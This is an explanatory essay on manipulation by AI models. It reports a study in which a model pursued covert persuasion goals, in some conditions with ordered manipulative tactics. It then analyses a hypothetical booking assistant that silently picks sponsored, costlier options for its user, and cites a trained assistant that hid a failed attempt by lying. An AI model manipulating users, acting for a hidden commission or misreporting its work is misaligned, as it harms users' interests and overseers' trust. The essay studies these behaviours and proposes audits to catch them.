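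Each participant considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements and gave a rating from 0 to 100. A third of them then read one-sided information on cards. The rest talked for at least five turns to the model, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to prefer the riskier of two funds. The model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive or invent facts with the other half. Afterwards, participants gave a second rating and made decisions that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus.

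A second AI model checked the conversations about public policy for the eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. In these conversations, the version instructed to manipulate was not detectably better at changing people's views or getting them to act. Both versions strengthened people's opinions more often than the cards did.

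Results on the other subjects were less consistent. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had, but no better at reversing one or getting people to invest their bonus. On supplements, it reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards did. The version without orders to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Indian participants' results also differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is a poor guide to results in another.

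People moved less towards the model's side when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it maligned others or made people doubt their surroundings. We can't tell from a correlation whether appeals to guilt and fear put people off or the model turned to them when someone was already resisting.

The outcome measures also do not measure manipulation by themselves, because they record any change of mind, including one produced by good arguments. The 8.8% shows that a model given a side to argue, as it was in both versions, may use manipulative tactics that nobody asked for. It is not evidence that the model developed an aim of its own.

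### When the assistant books without asking

Leo may soon tire of reading plans and tell the assistant to book the usual weekend. It then chooses the hotel and other details without consulting him. Tarsney's definition of manipulation covers statements, and here the assistant makes almost none. Definitions based on influencing someone's decision also fit badly, since Leo made no decision about the hotel. His complaint is closer to one against a human agent who takes a secret commission. Someone judging the case can still use Tarsney's comparison by applying it to the assistant's choice and asking whether Leo would have endorsed the booking if he had known the facts.

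The more people rely on such a system, the less likely they are to check it. Tarsney writes that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) uses Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for influence in default settings and automatic suggestions, where people get used to it.

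Silent bookings can also affect later plans. After a year of £300 weekends, Leo may come to believe that a trip to Edinburgh costs that much, and raise his limit to £330 to be safe. He will have based the new limit on prices that the assistant chose, though nobody argued for the increase.

Narwane and colleagues suggest adding friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and look. If the assistant asked Leo to confirm every sponsored choice, it would interrupt him five times a trip, and he would probably start clicking without reading. A single message before payment would be more useful: "These five choices cost £60 more than similar ones, and we earn commission on them." It would show him the total extra cost, which neither he nor Ana otherwise saw.

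A confirmation is not enough evidence of what happened. Users of the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained could not tell that it was lying, because they could not see the failed attempt. In Leo's case, the judge needs his request, the options the assistant found, the ones it rejected, and the commission on each. Without the rejected options, a receipt for £300 makes it look as if the assistant carried out his plan within budget.

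If the developer cooperates, an auditor can also measure the effect of sponsorship directly. Suppose the auditor sends the assistant the same request 400 times, with Northway's sponsorship switched on for half, and the assistant chooses Northway's hotel 70% of the time with sponsorship and 30% without. Assuming sponsorship never stops the assistant from choosing Northway, it accounts for 40 of every 70 Northway bookings made with sponsorship on, or 57%. If the figures are the same for all five details, about £34 of the £60 that Leo overpaid on each trip is due to the sponsorship.

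This audit works only if the assistant has information about who the sponsor is. A bias from training or an accident would appear equally in both halves of the test, and might account for some of the 30%. To find such a bias, the auditor would have to compare Northway's offers with the equally good but cheaper ones that the assistant passed over.
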